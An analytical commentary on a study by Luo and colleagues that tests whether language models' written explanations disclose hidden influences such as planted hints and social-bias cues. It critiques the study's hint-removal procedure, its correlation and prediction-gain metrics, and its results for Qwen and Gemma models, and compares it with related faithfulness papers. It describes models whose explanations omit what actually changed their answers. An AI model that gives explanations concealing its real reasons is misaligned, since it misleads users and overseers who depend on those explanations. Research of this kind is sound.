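Luo and colleagues prove that their procedure guarantees a hint-verbalisation score of 1. If the explanation doesn't cite the hint, the procedure deletes the hint, and the model receives the original question again. With randomness turned off, it gives its original answer, so the test no longer counts the hint as having changed the answer and excludes the question. This leaves only questions where the explanation cited the hint.

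Much of the rise in correlation also follows from the design. Each input had two concepts, the question and the hint, and Luo and colleagues calculated one correlation over all the inputs. They had chosen questions where the hint mattered, so many hints began with a large effect and a low credit rate. Deleting an uncredited hint brings its effect close to zero, where its credit rate already was. The correlation has to rise if the second model deletes the right text and the tested model's explanations credit the same concepts each time. The results of 0.87 and 0.92 are good evidence that both conditions usually held, but not that the explanations disclosed more of the models' reasons.

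The prediction gain is a more independent check because it doesn't compare removal effects with credit rates. The design still favors a gain, since a predictor who isn't told about the hint will do better once the hint no longer affects the answer. The gains are also uncertain, because their 95% intervals reach down to zero for both models.

The social-bias questions are a harder test because nobody planted the hidden influence. Luo and colleagues used 100 questions, 30 responses to each version and a third model, Qwen3.5-27B. They also tried a combined method, in which the model splits the question into smaller ones and answers each in a separate conversation.

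| Model | Correlation: untreated, removal, combined | Prediction gain: untreated, removal, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780, 0.786, 0.890 | 0.006, 0.010, 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733, 0.803, 0.843 | 0.054, 0.041, 0.180 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622, 0.819, 0.801 | 0.102, 0.134, 0.066 |

Most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Luo and colleagues also counted hidden concepts, which, relative to the other concepts in the question, have a much larger effect than their credit rate. Removal cut the count from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but the count rose from 15 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B. That model's explanations were the least consistent. Pairs of its responses to the same question differed in whether they credited a concept 11.4% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Gemma. The procedure therefore removed different concepts on different runs,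 which created new hidden influences.

This partial failure shows that the benefits aren't guaranteed outside the hint questions. The measurement can also miss concepts, because Qwen3.5-27B lists and edits them for both the procedure and the correlation test. If it leaves a concept off its list, the procedure won't remove it and the test won't count it.

None of the three tests checks whether the second answer is correct. Luo and colleagues reason that hidden concepts are often ones that shouldn't affect the answer, such as gender in hiring. In the medical example, however, the hidden concept was the patient's mental status. The same procedure would delete it and ask the model again for a treatment.

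### Where the tests disagree

Telling a model to ignore the hint made its explanations look more faithful on one test and less faithful on another. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.475, while hint verbalisation fell from 0.225 to 0.019. Both changes make sense if the instruction reduced the hint's influence. Explanations that don't mention the hint fit better when it has less influence, which raises the correlation. But hint verbalisation covers only the answers that the hint still changed, and a model told to ignore the hint is unlikely to cite it in its explanation.

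On the social-bias questions, the untreated models had correlations between 0.62 and 0.78, but their explanations barely helped predict their answers. This may be partly because an explanation can score well on the correlation test by crediting the right concept without indicating which way that concept pushed the answer, which the predictor needs to know. For Gemma, the combined method raised the correlation by 0.18 but lowered the prediction gain by 0.04, though the intervals overlap.

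*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also evaluates separately whether a model's written reasoning reveals the influence of a cue and whether a simulator can use the reasoning to predict answers to changed questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats the ability to predict answers from an explanation as a special case of faithfulness, and tests it with people as well as language models because it aims to find out whether explanations are useful.

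The same test can support opposite conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped to predict behaviour for every model it evaluated, and that a model's own explanations contained information an outside observer couldn't supply. In Luo and colleagues' hint experiment, however, the untreated models' explanations made predictions worse. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* took its changed questions from real data, such as records of heart disease patients, while Luo and colleagues kept only questions where a planted hint had already changed the answer. A model's explanations may help to predict how it handles ordinary patients and still leave out a hint that changed its answer.
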